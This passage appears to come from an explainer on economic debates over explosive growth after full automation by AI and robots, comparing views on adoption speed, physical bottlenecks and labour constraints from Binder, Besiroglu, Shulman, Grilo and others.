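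### Could slow adoption prevent it?

Binder argues that economists who expect slow growth, such as Daron Acemoglu, implicitly assume that full automation won't happen. In AI Frontiers, he adds that slow adoption would only postpone explosive growth, and that regulation would struggle to stop it because some country would always be tempted by the profits. Delay still matters for forecasts of a particular decade. A country that allowed robots would also need suppliers of chips and machine tools willing to sell to it.

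Some sceptics doubt that machines can take over enough physical work. Justified Posteriors, an economics podcast, discusses a model by Konrad Kording and a co-author that divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. The physical sector limits total output, which levels off however much AI grows. Binder's result differs because his robots can expand the physical sector too. Discover Magazine's *AI Will Drive Explosive Growth in the Global Economy* covers an analysis by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who take the case for explosive growth seriously. The article lists the difficulty of building capable robots and introducing them safely among the objections that are harder to dismiss.

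Researchers also disagree about how much the number of AI workers matters. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman argues that going from millions of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs to billions or trillions of AI equivalents should change the economy as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Besiroglu, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, says that calling this kind of change an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines were essential, but so were mines, railways and new kinds of firms, which took decades to build.

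Binder argues that people freed from other work could do the tasks that robots can't. If one task in 20 still needed a person, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that people can move to whichever job needs them. In 1944, for instance, American foundries could not find enough workers even though the national shortage was small.

Vasco Grilo reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder. Grilo accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion is possible, but thinks his work provides very little evidence about how likely it is. This seems right, because an input-output table can show how fast an automated economy could copy itself, but not when robots will be able to run a foundry.
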